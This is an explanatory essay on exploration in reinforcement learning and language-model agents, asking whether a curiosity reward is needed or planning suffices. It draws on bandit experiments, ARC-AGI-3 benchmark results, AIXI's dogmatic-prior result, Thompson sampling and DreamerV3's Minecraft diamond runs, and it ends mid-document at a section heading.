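Rentschler and Roberts trained a network that learned to explore without a curiosity reward. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, and trained a small set of added parameters. The network reads a record of past actions, observations and rewards, and estimates the value of each available action.

In the simpler task, the agent repeatedly chooses among three options, each of which gives a reward with its own fixed probability. In the other, Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and receives a reward of 1/t if it arrives in t steps. After each episode, a new task replaces the old one with probability 1/n, so a task lasts n episodes on average.

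Three conditions have been proposed for exploration to emerge from ordinary reward: tasks repeat, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training credits early choices with rewards from later episodes.

They first tested an agent with all three. Its tasks lasted 30 episodes on average, it remembered 1,024 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), and each episode counted 90% as much as the one before. It scored 0.704 with the three options, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by an agent that already knows the right answer.

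Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.614. It draws one plausible payoff probability for each option from the agent's current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw, so it often tries options whose payoffs are uncertain. The ε-greedy rule scored 0.499. Rentschler and Roberts expected to beat both, because both are designed to do well in the long run, not in short tasks.

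They then reduced the repetition or the memory and left everything else the same:

| Setting | Three options | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per task, 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
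| 32 tokens | −0.052 | not given |

The value of information predicts this pattern, since a discovery is worth nothing to an agent that has forgotten it or moved on to a different task. Frozen Lake needs more memory because each episode takes up more tokens. With the three options, a memory of 256 tokens did at least as well as one of 1,024, so extra memory doesn't seem to help once the agent has enough.

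The low scores are weaker evidence that the agent stopped exploring, because Rentschler and Roberts judged exploration mainly by total reward. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, also scored about zero (−0.066) when tasks lasted one episode, since no method can gain reward by exploring a task that is about to end. An agent could therefore score near zero whether it had stopped seeking information or was still seeking it without benefit.

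Giving later episodes no weight in training removes the third condition, so the agent has no incentive to give up reward in one episode to learn something for the next. Surprisingly, its performance with the three options hardly changed, and in Frozen Lake it fell only to 0.408.

Rentschler and Roberts suspect that some of the exploration comes from an effect they call *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. The network's value estimates seem to vary irregularly with the exact contents of its memory, somewhat like random draws from a range of plausible values. This variation leads the agent to try different options while it has little evidence, and it settles on one as evidence accumulates. In repeated trials of the same task, the agent's choices did start out varied and become more consistent. Rentschler and Roberts offer no theoretical proof of this mechanism. If they are right, some of the exploration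 was accidental, though useful, and neither a curiosity reward nor the value of information would explain it.

The agent also explored unevenly. Over ten trials in one Frozen Lake grid, it spent about half of the first three episodes on the starting square. Later it moved around more of the grid and rarely fell into holes. In some trials it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal by luck and then stopped exploring.

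The training data matter even more for the debate about curiosity. Rentschler and Roberts collected all the data beforehand by choosing actions uniformly at random, and they filled the agent's memory with records of random play before each test. Because they had already done the first exploration, the agent never had to discover during training that trying things is worthwhile.

Random actions aren't a curiosity reward, so the experiment still shows that some agents can learn to explore without one. But it doesn't refute the bootstrapping argument, which concerns environments where random actions almost never lead to reward. Random actions quickly find a good option among three, but they would have produced few useful examples in the nine-room maze, where an agent without a curiosity reward never reached the goal.

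### When training teaches an agent to avoid exploring

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found tasks where training for total reward fails for a different reason. Rewards in these tasks are easy to find, but exploring reduces the agent's reward at first and increases the total only if the agent then makes good use of what it found. An untrained agent can't do that, so it gets less reward when it explores, and it learns to stop exploring.

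In Norman and Clune's simplest example, the agent chooses among several options 100 times. The first option always pays 0.5. The others pay 0 on average, but the best of them usually pays more than 0.5. They tested RL², an established method that trains a network with memory to maximize total reward. In four of five training runs, the network learned to take the sure 0.5 every time and earned 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling.

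When the guaranteed reward was reduced from 0.5 to 0, RL² learned to explore and earned a high total reward. It did better in this less rewarding environment because it no longer had to give up a guaranteed reward to try the other options.

This probably explains much of the difference from Rentschler and Roberts's results. Their three options all look equally good at the start, so an agent loses nothing on average by trying one instead of another. Training on random data may also have helped, because such data continue to cover every option, even those that an agent collecting its own data would have begun to avoid and stopped learning about.

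A second task tests whether a curiosity reward solves the problem. The agent moves around a dark grid for ten episodes, and hidden locations give rewards between −4 and 2. These rewards average −1, so visiting a new location lowers the agent's score on average. One in three locations gives a positive reward, averaging 1 per visit, so exploring raises the total reward only if the agent later returns to the good locations more than three times. RL² scored 0.2 and hardly moved. HyperX, which adds a reward for novelty and reduces it to zero over training, scored −0.2. It moved more, mostly into places it had already visited, and failed to use what it found.

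In a more complex maze, the agent could see three reward locations but couldn't tell which were good. Each had a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gave −1. RL² learned to spin in place so that it never touched any of them. HyperX did only slightly better.

So the fading curiosity reward that Byrnes recommends was little help here. HyperX's bonus was designed for environments where reward is rare, and such a bonus may be too weak or badly timed when the task reward punishes exploration.

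Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploiting policy learns to maximize reward in the current episode, given the record of earlier ones. The exploring policy gets credit when the exploiting policy does better after an exploring episode than before it. After training, the researchers choose how many episodes the agent explores before it switches to exploiting.

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | HyperX | Random play |
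|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sure option, 100 choices | 127.7 | 56.1 | not compared | 5.2 |
| Dark grid | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

The exploring policy has its own objective, separate from maximizing total reward. But it gets credit for information only when that information leads to more task reward, so this objective is close to Howard's value of information, measured by trial and error. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that training on total task reward is always enough, but they don't support adding a reward for novelty or surprise.

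First-Explore's exploring policy learns only to help the next exploiting episode, so it won't carry out an investigation that needs several episodes to become useful. It also ignores penalties while exploring. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe in a real kitchen and endangers people, and suggest adding a separate safety penalty.

### ARC-AGI-3

Testing whether an agent seeks information in use is easier than determining how it learned to explore. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation built for this purpose. A player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. Except for some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They kept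 a game only if at least two out of ten people could finish it on their first encounter.

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a strong human player:

score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Thinking doesn't count against the score, but every action in the game does, even one that only tests what a key does. A player has to explore enough to avoid getting stuck, but it loses points if it explores more than that.

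The prompt gives the models one instruction, which is that they are playing a game and the goal is to win. That goal gives them a reason to seek information whether or not they are curious.

In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out how the game used it. This suggests that the low scores weren't mainly due to a lack of curiosity.

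In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth that another dipped or poured paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. A stronger drive to try new things would probably not have fixed either mistake.

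Better memory did help, as it had for Rentschler and Roberts. The standard test setup discarded a model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining the model.

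By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its reasoning. In a run with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems could finish the games.

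Other models caught up within weeks. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 needed a test setup with a provider adapter to reach its score. The same table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's result with preserved reasoning, so the other November scores may also depend on such setups.

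Researchers had meanwhile shown that weaker models benefit from explicit help with exploration. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, built a system around Claude Opus 4.8 that writes a program to predict each game and revises it whenever a prediction fails. The system also counts what has happened each time it tried a given action on a given type of object, and uses the counts to decide what to test next. Each combination gets a priority of

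1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of tries)

An untested combination has a priority of 1. If four tries all had the same result, the priority falls to 0.2, but if they split evenly between two results, it falls only to 0.6. The games contain no randomness, so mixed results mean that the program has overlooked some relevant difference and are worth investigating. The rule would fail with a source of random results, such as a noisy television, because the program would keep investigating differences that don't exist.

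The complete system scored 78.4% on the public games, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8 alone. Removing the part that tracks uncertainty lowered the score by about 20 points, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the system. The priorities guide the choices of an already trained model and add no reward during training, so they are closer to BAMCP's search bonus than to a curiosity reward. Astra later did well without this machinery, which fits the idea that such corrections matter less as planners improve, although the two systems played different sets of games.

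### What the scores leave open about training

Astra's results show that a system told only to win can seek out the information it needs, using fewer actions than most people do. This makes it hard to argue that a capable agent needs an active curiosity reward while it is in use.

The low action counts also suggest that Astra spent little effort on curiosity for its own sake. A player strongly drawn to novelty would probably try objects and keys it didn't need. This is only indirect evidence, because the scores don't separate exploratory actions from the rest, and each level ends as soon as the player wins. A better test would be to leave Astra in a game with nothing left to win, as with the robot that already has its battery.

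None of this shows which rewards OpenAI used to train the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders don't know much about how the system works. OpenAI might have used a curiosity reward at some stage, or trained the model to win thousands of other games with task reward alone. Either could produce the same scores, and so could habits of inquiry the model picked up from human writing.

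Some researchers add curiosity bonuses when they train language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, CDE and CoVo. Both give the model extra reward for responses with high *perplexity*, meaning text to which the model assigns low probability. CoVo combines this with a reward for consistency among the model's lines of reasoning.

These bonuses can keep a model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. But Amayuelas and colleagues object that the bonuses reward varied output, not learning about the world. A model could earn the bonus by phrasing a familiar argument in an unusual way. In this respect the bonuses are more like Boltzmann exploration, which makes an agent's choices more varied, than like a reward for information gain.

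### Do language-model agents explore, or only sample?

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of curiosity rewards, make a broader criticism. They argue that current language-model agents aren't curious at all and explore only "stochastically", by sampling. In use, a language model is a fixed function from the text in its context to probabilities for the next token. New observations change the text, but not the function. They would reserve the word "curious" for an agent that

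1. predicts how its environment will respond to its actions;
2. improves those predictions from what it observes in the current episode;
3. chooses actions partly for how much it expects its predictions to improve;
4. keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

They add a fifth requirement for open-ended work, that the agent decide for itself what to investigate.

The fixed-function argument is too weak, because an ideal Bayes-adaptive planner is also a fixed function from its history to its next action, and it does all its learning in its belief state. A trained network could do the same with its context. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that learning from context can meet the first two requirements, and they leave open how much more it could do. Their conclusion about systems whose workings nobody can inspect is only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them.

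The dispute over the third requirement is mostly about what "curious" means. Amayuelas and colleagues say that the requirement excludes agents whose choices depend entirely on task reward. In their proposed test, an agent chooses among several actions with similar task value. Researchers check whether it prefers the more informative action, and whether that preference disappears when they remove the curiosity signal. An ideal planner would fail this test because the value it assigns to each action already includes everything the information could do for its task. If two actions have the same value, it has no reason to prefer the more informative one. The planner isn't curious by their definition, though it has every ability that its task requires.

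The prediction and memory requirements concern ability. Work by Engländer and others, cited by Amayuelas and colleagues, found that language-model agents discover useful information in their surroundings but then fail to act on it. That matches the failures of the models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but not what Astra did later. In one setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a separate program for a maze game to check its predictions against what it observed.

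Astra scores lower without preserved reasoning, which suggests that under some conditions it still has trouble retaining what it learns. Nobody seems to have tested it in the ways Amayuelas and colleagues propose, such as checking whether its predictions stay accurate after a reset that erases its context but keeps its notes. Success within one game also doesn't show that a model can build up knowledge over months.

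Choosing what to investigate may be the most important ability in the dispute, but ARC-AGI-3 can't test it because the prompt supplies the goal. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that even for systems that have made real discoveries, such as AlphaEvolve, people chose the problems and supplied the measures of success. They know of no system that meets all five requirements.

An agent may not need a curiosity reward to ask good questions. The AI in Byrnes's solar-cell example could choose which questions about materials to pursue by judging how much the answers might improve the cell. A curiosity reward would matter more if the agent had no such goal, or had one too vague to guide its choice of questions.

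## Whether planning can start from ignorance

GPT-6 Astra knows a great deal before it starts a new game, but the bootstrapping argument concerns an agent that knows nothing. Anyone who thinks planning is enough has to explain what such an agent would plan with. It would need a prior, enough computing power to calculate the value of information, and a model that can represent what it might discover. A curiosity reward makes up for the lack of some of these better than others.

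### Why an ideal planner may abandon the best option

The planner again chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.6 and an unknown one whose chance of giving a reward of 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. The choice now repeats forever, and each reward counts 90% as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe option is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Trying the unknown option once, then keeping it after a success and returning to the safe one after a failure, is worth 0.5 + 0.9(½ × 6.67 + ½ × 6) = 6.2, so an ideal planner tries the unknown option.

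If the first try of the unknown option fails, the planner never tries it again. It now expects the option to pay off a third of the time, so another try would earn 0.267 less on average than the known option. Even if that try revealed the exact payoff probability, the planner's average reward would rise by only 0.021 per step, because there is just a 16% chance that the unknown option is better. All the later steps together count as much as nine full steps, so the knowledge would be worth 0.19, which is less than the 0.267 lost by trying.

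Suppose the unknown option actually succeeds 90% of the time. One time in ten the first try fails, and the planner settles for 0.6 forever when it could have averaged 0.9. This is called *incomplete learning*. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces proofs of it from Rothschild in 1974 to Brezzi and Lai in 2000, and notes that it depends on discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting does learn completely. If future rewards count in full forever, even a tiny improvement per step eventually outweighs the reward given up for another try.

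No other way of acting earns more discounted reward than the planner's, averaged over all the payoff probabilities it considered possible. A curiosity reward that kept it trying would help it find the 90% option more often but would lower its average reward. Incomplete learning is therefore a reason to add curiosity only if the designers want the truth for its own sake or don't trust the prior.

### A prior that forbids exploration

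Designers sometimes have good reason not to trust it. The best-known attempt at a planner that can start from ignorance is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate:

ξ = Σν w(ν) ν

Here ν is one such environment, w(ν) is its prior weight, and ξ is the weighted mixture of the environments' predictions. A common choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that simulates ν, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. No computer can run AIXI, but it seems to need no knowledge of any particular environment.

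The length of a program depends on the programming language, though. For an agent that only predicts, this hardly matters, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an agent that acts has no such protection. They build a prior under which AIXI never explores:

1. Choose any computable rule of behavior π, such as "stay in the corridor and never open a door".
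2. Define an environment, "hell", that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent obeys π. If the agent ever disobeys, it gets a reward of 0 forever.
3. Choose a small number ε and form a new prior, ξ′ = ½ hell + (ε/2) ξ. Every computable environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is as legitimate a prior as ξ.
4. While the agent obeys, hell and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can favor one over the other. The probability of hell stays at 1/(1 + ε).
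5. Scale rewards and values to lie between 0 and 1. Disobeying is worth nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) on average. The agent obeys as long as it expects more than ε from obeying.

If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that opening a door leads to hell, and opening one is worth at most 0.0099. If it expects an average reward of 0.02 from standing in the corridor, it will stand there forever. Leike and Hutter call this kind of starting belief a *dogmatic prior*. It can make AIXI stick with any option whose expected reward isn't too close to zero. When AIXI earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, the prior can keep it following a rule that gets only a third of them right, even though random guessing would get half.

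A longer horizon made the agent in the four-step example start exploring, but here a long horizon makes the threat effective. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at the digit task if only the next reward counts, because a threat about later rewards can't deter it.

The construction shows that terrible priors exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary ones are terrible. Leike and Hutter consider this prior unnatural, but they found no good way to exclude it. A designer might require a programming language that can imitate a standard one with little extra code, but the dogmatic language meets that requirement, needing only about 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. The translation in the other direction is longer because it has to describe π, but a policy like "never open a door" takes little code to describe.

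The result also extends beyond AIXI to Bayesian agents in general. Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, a class of environments where the agent can always get back to where it was, combined with a horizon that keeps growing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that the problem can arise in any class of environments from which an agent may be unable to recover. That includes most places where a robot could break. A real agent could acquire a milder version of the dogmatic prior from a designer who exaggerates a danger, and it would keep the error for the same reason, because it never collects the evidence against it. (Designers might also induce such caution on purpose, as a safety measure.)

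### How Thompson sampling escapes

Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs, also works for whole environments. In the version that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, analyze, the agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, according to the agent's current probabilities.
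2. Follow the best plan for that environment until nearly all the reward that counts, after discounting, lies behind it.
3. Update the probabilities and draw again.

Under the dogmatic prior, an ordinary planner multiplies the value of whatever might be behind a door by about 1% and decides not to look. The Thompson sampler instead draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the real one. About 99% of the early draws are hell, and the robot stays in the corridor. The rest are other environments, and in some of those the best plan is to open a door. If the robot opens one and later gets any reward, which would be impossible in hell, the probability of the hell environment falls to zero.

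Leike and colleagues prove that, in every environment to which the prior gives some weight, the average gap between this agent's future reward and the best achievable reward shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't establish how fast the gap shrinks, and it would shrink more slowly under a more dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling for this problem, but claims only that the method alleviates it.

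Thompson sampling can also be very wasteful. In an example like one that Leike and colleagues give, an agent has 101 options. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other hundred gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian planner that discounts future rewards enough takes the 0.99 every time and scores 1 point less than perfect play over 100 steps. Thompson sampling never draws an environment in which the first option is best, so it tries the others one by one and scores about 50 points less than perfect play. If the environment does contain a hell, Thompson sampling also eventually leads the agent into it. Leike and colleagues concede that the agent still meets their standard, because once it is trapped, every action is equally bad and therefore optimal.

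None of this involves a curiosity reward. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, uses something close to one, since it has phases in which it maximizes expected information gain. It also overcomes bad priors, but Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A simple weighted curiosity reward would have the same problem. If a robot is 99% sure that a door leads to hell, opening it yields about 0.08 bits of information on average. To make the robot open the door, the designer would have to value those 0.08 bits above nearly all its future reward, and a robot with that reward would also go through doors that really are fatal.

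An agent with a bad prior needs something that sometimes overrides its estimates. Curiosity can do this, and so can random draws or a rule that assumes the best about whatever the agent hasn't tried. The agent can't tell from the corridor whether its prior is bad or the danger is real, so with any of these methods it has to take the risk.

### What exact planning costs

Even with a good prior, the planner has to compare what it might learn along every possible course of action. If a robot has 4 actions and each can lead to 10 observations, one step has 40 possible outcomes, two steps have 1,600 and ten steps have about 10¹⁶. A planner that knows the building can treat two routes to the same room as equivalent once it gets there, but a planner that is still learning can't do this if the routes passed different doors, because the robot would arrive with different beliefs.

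The amount of computation depends on how compactly the agent can summarize its evidence. In the safe-or-unknown example, only the numbers of successes and failures matter, not their order, so a thousand tries produce at most 501,501 belief states, which an ordinary computer can handle. With ten unknown options, the number rises to about 5 × 10⁴¹. The Gittins index avoids this growth when the options are independent, but in a building they rarely are, since a key in one room may open a door in another.

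Every approximation misses some information worth having. A planner with a short horizon ignores investigations whose benefits come after that horizon. The *knowledge gradient* rule values each try as if it were the last chance to learn. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) warns that this rule, like always choosing what looks best, can lead to incomplete learning. The paper proves that its own algorithm drives the agent's uncertainty to zero. BAMCP, which draws a possible world for each simulation, can miss rare possibilities. If a world has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a search of 1,000 simulations has a 90% chance of never drawing it, and the planner then gives no weight to finding out whether it is real.

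These omissions are most harmful at the start, when the agent has the most possibilities to consider and the payoffs are furthest away. But designers can correct for them, as they can for other limits on planning, in the planner's estimates as well as in the reward.

### Things the model has no terms for

Suppose the building has pads in the floor that recharge any robot standing on them. The robot's model describes rooms, doors and batteries, but floors do nothing in every version of the world the model includes. The possibility that a pad recharges robots therefore has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule can't raise it, because the rule multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well that possibility predicts the evidence. The planner gives no value to stepping on a pad, however long its horizon or powerful its computer.

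An experienced agent can partly get around this. If unfamiliar objects have often turned out to be useful, it can expect some benefit from examining a strange floor tile without knowing what the benefit will be. Byrnes expects an AI that already knows a lot to have learned this habit. A newly initialized network has no such experience, which is the best reason to think planning can't start from nothing. AIXI avoids the problem only by considering every computable world, which no real agent can do.

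A reward for prediction error doesn't require the missing concept. When the robot happens to roll over a pad, its charge goes up although the model predicted a drop. The robot gets a reward for the error, so it returns and collects more data about pads. Its learning algorithm can then use the data to learn a feature that distinguishes pads from ordinary floor. Once the model predicts the charge correctly, the curiosity reward disappears, but the robot now has a practical reason to use pads.

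So the reward leads the agent to gather data, and a separate process has to form the concept. If the model can't learn to distinguish pads from floor, the error never shrinks and the pad keeps earning reward, like the noisy television. The reward may also depend on the model's concepts, because curiosity methods calculate it from the agent's internal model, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026). If that model discards a detail, the detail may never produce surprise. Random network distillation partly avoids this problem because its prediction target doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

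Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, show what happens when concepts and curiosity develop together. Their agents explore a small grid with walls, ice that makes movement unpredictable, and lava that kills. The tabular agent starts with the right concepts, its position and the direction it faces. The other agent uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that must learn its own description of the world from images. The researchers rewarded each agent for novelty, for information gain, for empowerment (control over what happens next), or for combinations of the last two.

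Given the right concepts, the agent that sought only information gain discovered the most but often slid into lava while trying to predict the ice. The agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths, because the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it had little control there.

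When the agent had to learn its concepts, the novelty reward stopped working well. The internal description of familiar places kept changing slightly as the network trained, so the agent could collect novelty rewards without going anywhere new. Its observations and actions were the least varied of any agent's. The agent rewarded for information gain did well in predictable grids, but in grids with randomly moving walls it kept watching the walls. This was partly because of how Mantiuk and colleagues measured information gain for this agent. They compared the model's prediction with its interpretation of the next observation, which is closer to a reward for surprise, so the walls' random movement kept producing reward (the "noisy television" problem).

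The researchers then tested the DreamerV3 agents in new grids with task reward alone. Agents that had been trained on novelty or information gain did better in predictable grids, and those trained on empowerment did better in random ones. Combinations generally did at least as well as any single reward. The study doesn't report an agent trained on task reward throughout, so we can't tell whether any of these rewards was necessary. It does show that a curiosity reward is least reliable while the agent's concepts are still forming, which is when the agent needs one according to the bootstrapping argument.

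*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) let agents explore without a task and then gave them one. Keeping both the learned model of how the world responds and the behavior learned while exploring contributed most to their later performance. If the benefit comes from the model, other ways of getting a good model should work too.

### How DreamerV3 found diamonds

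A major test of learning from scratch is finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use them to mine stone and iron, and then dig deep underground with an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds without human data or a sequence of training tasks adjusted to its progress. It did so in all ten training runs, each within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time.

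DreamerV3 had no curiosity reward. It did have help from other sources:

- *Intermediate rewards.* The agent earned 1 point the first time in each episode that it got any of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each one restored.
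- *Randomness.* The agent drew each action at random from probabilities set by its network, with 1% of the probability spread evenly over all actions. Training also included a small bonus for keeping those probabilities varied.
- *An easier game.* The agent could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke within a few steps. In the normal game a player has to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an untrained agent with 25 actions would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of breaking a block of wood that way.

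The agent gets the bonus for varied actions whether or not it encounters anything new, so the bonus isn't a curiosity reward in the sense used here. DreamerV3 also didn't plan in order to learn. It trained by simulating sequences of about 15 steps in its learned model and estimating the reward beyond them, without accounting for how its beliefs would change. The result is therefore little evidence for Bayes-adaptive planning, though it is good evidence that random action and intermediate rewards can replace early curiosity when the learning algorithm is good enough.

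A rough calculation shows why the intermediate rewards matter. Suppose each of the 12 items required exactly five correct actions in a row, out of 25 possible actions. An agent acting at random would complete a given sequence about once in 10 million attempts. If it learned each sequence as soon as it succeeded, it would need about 117 million attempts for all 12. With a reward only for the diamond, it would have to get all 60 actions right by chance in a single attempt, which would take more than 10⁸³ attempts. The real game allows many routes to each item, so the true numbers are far smaller, but the agent would still need far more attempts without the intermediate rewards.

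The learning algorithm also mattered. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that DreamerV3 scored 9.1 on average, while three other algorithms given the same rewards averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 and never found a diamond. Most of DreamerV3's performance came from learning to reconstruct what it saw, which requires neither task reward nor curiosity. Every DreamerV3 run found diamonds at some point, but by the end of training the agents found them in only 0.4% of episodes.

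The same algorithm also played the Atari games that random network distillation had become known for, which have no list of milestones. Without a curiosity reward, it scored 26,432 in Private Eye, about three times the score of random network distillation. But it scored 0 in Pitfall! and only 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, well below the human average. Better learning removed the need for curiosity in Private Eye, but apparently not in the other two games.

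### Human data and other substitutes

Demonstrations can show an agent useful behavior that random action fails to produce. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a successor that learned the diamond task entirely from a fixed set of recorded experience, without exploring on its own during training. The task takes people about 24,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 did it with the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, crafting items through the game's own menus. Recordings of skilled play contain many long button presses, so the agent never has to discover them.

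Pretraining on human text or video is the broadest substitute because it helps with all the obstacles discussed so far. It supplies concepts, a rough prior about what is likely and useful, and habits of inquiry that reduce the amount of planning needed. Voyager, an agent that used a language model to play Minecraft, obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's, but it used commands that people had programmed for the game, such as one for mining a named material nearby.

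Pretraining can also supply a bad prior. For example, language models mistook unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris. Pretraining helps least with subjects that people know little about. An AI studying a material nobody has made before can't copy anyone's experiments on it, but it can still apply general knowledge of how to run experiments.

Intermediate rewards have a similar limit. DreamerV3 earned points for each of the 12 steps to a diamond, which someone had to know in advance. For an open problem, designers often can't write such a list, and a wrong one could reward the agent for following a dead end. Random action needs no knowledge, but it works only when a few lucky actions can produce a useful result.

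### The agents that still need a push

The bootstrapping argument still applies to an agent that starts with random parameters, has no human data, faces rewards too rare to find by acting randomly, and has no designer who can list the intermediate steps. Such an agent needs some source of direction, and a curiosity reward is an easy and general one, though Go-Explore showed that it isn't the only one. The argument doesn't apply to an agent built on a pretrained language model, at least in areas that human writing covers well. For a pretrained agent in an unfamiliar area, the answer is less clear and probably depends on whether its general habits of inquiry carry over.

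What nobody seems to have tested is whether planning over uncertain models could do the same job as a curiosity reward for an agent that learns from scratch. Minecraft would be a suitable place to find out. Researchers could start with DreamerV3 and remove the intermediate rewards one at a time until it no longer finds diamonds within 100 million steps. At that level of difficulty, they could compare three agents with the same network size, computing budget and number of training runs:

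| Agent | If a curiosity reward is necessary | If planning is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward and random action | Fails | Fails |
| The same, plus a curiosity reward that fades to zero | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Task reward only, planning with several uncertain models | Fails | Succeeds |

The agent in the last row would train several models on the same experience, each with different initial guesses about where unexplored actions lead and whether they bring task reward. It would pick one model at random, follow the best plan under that model for a while, and then pick again. This is Thompson sampling with learned models, and the reward would include no bonus for novelty or disagreement. DreamerV3 starts out predicting zero reward everywhere because random predictions slow down early learning. The researchers would have to change this, since an agent that expects no reward from unexplored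 actions has no reason to try them.

A critic could object that optimistic guesses about unexplored places amount to a curiosity reward. The researchers could test this by telling each agent, partway through training, that no more task reward is available. The planner should stop exploring, while an agent whose curiosity reward hasn't yet faded should keep exploring. If the planner passed this test and found diamonds about as often as the curious agent, the bootstrapping argument would fail even for agents that learn from scratch. If only the curious agent found diamonds, even when the planner was given more models and longer horizons, Byrnes would have the evidence that Montezuma's Revenge didn't quite provide.

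## What human and animal curiosity shows

Animals begin life knowing far less than a pretrained language model, and many seem curious. If an innate reward produces their curiosity, then at least one successful kind of learner relies on a curiosity reward. But planning can also make an animal look curious, so to distinguish the two explanations, researchers need situations in which an innate reward and planning lead to different choices.

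Researchers can vary how many decisions are still to come. A planner choosing between a safe and an unknown option should explore more when more choices remain, and not at all on the last one. An innate drive for novelty or knowledge doesn't depend on how many choices remain, so an animal with one should seek information even when it can't use it, and may give something up to get it. Such behavior wouldn't rule out planning, since an animal could have a drive and also plan. It could also arise without an innate drive, if the animal has learned that information is usually worth having and keeps seeking it where it isn't.

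### When more choices remain

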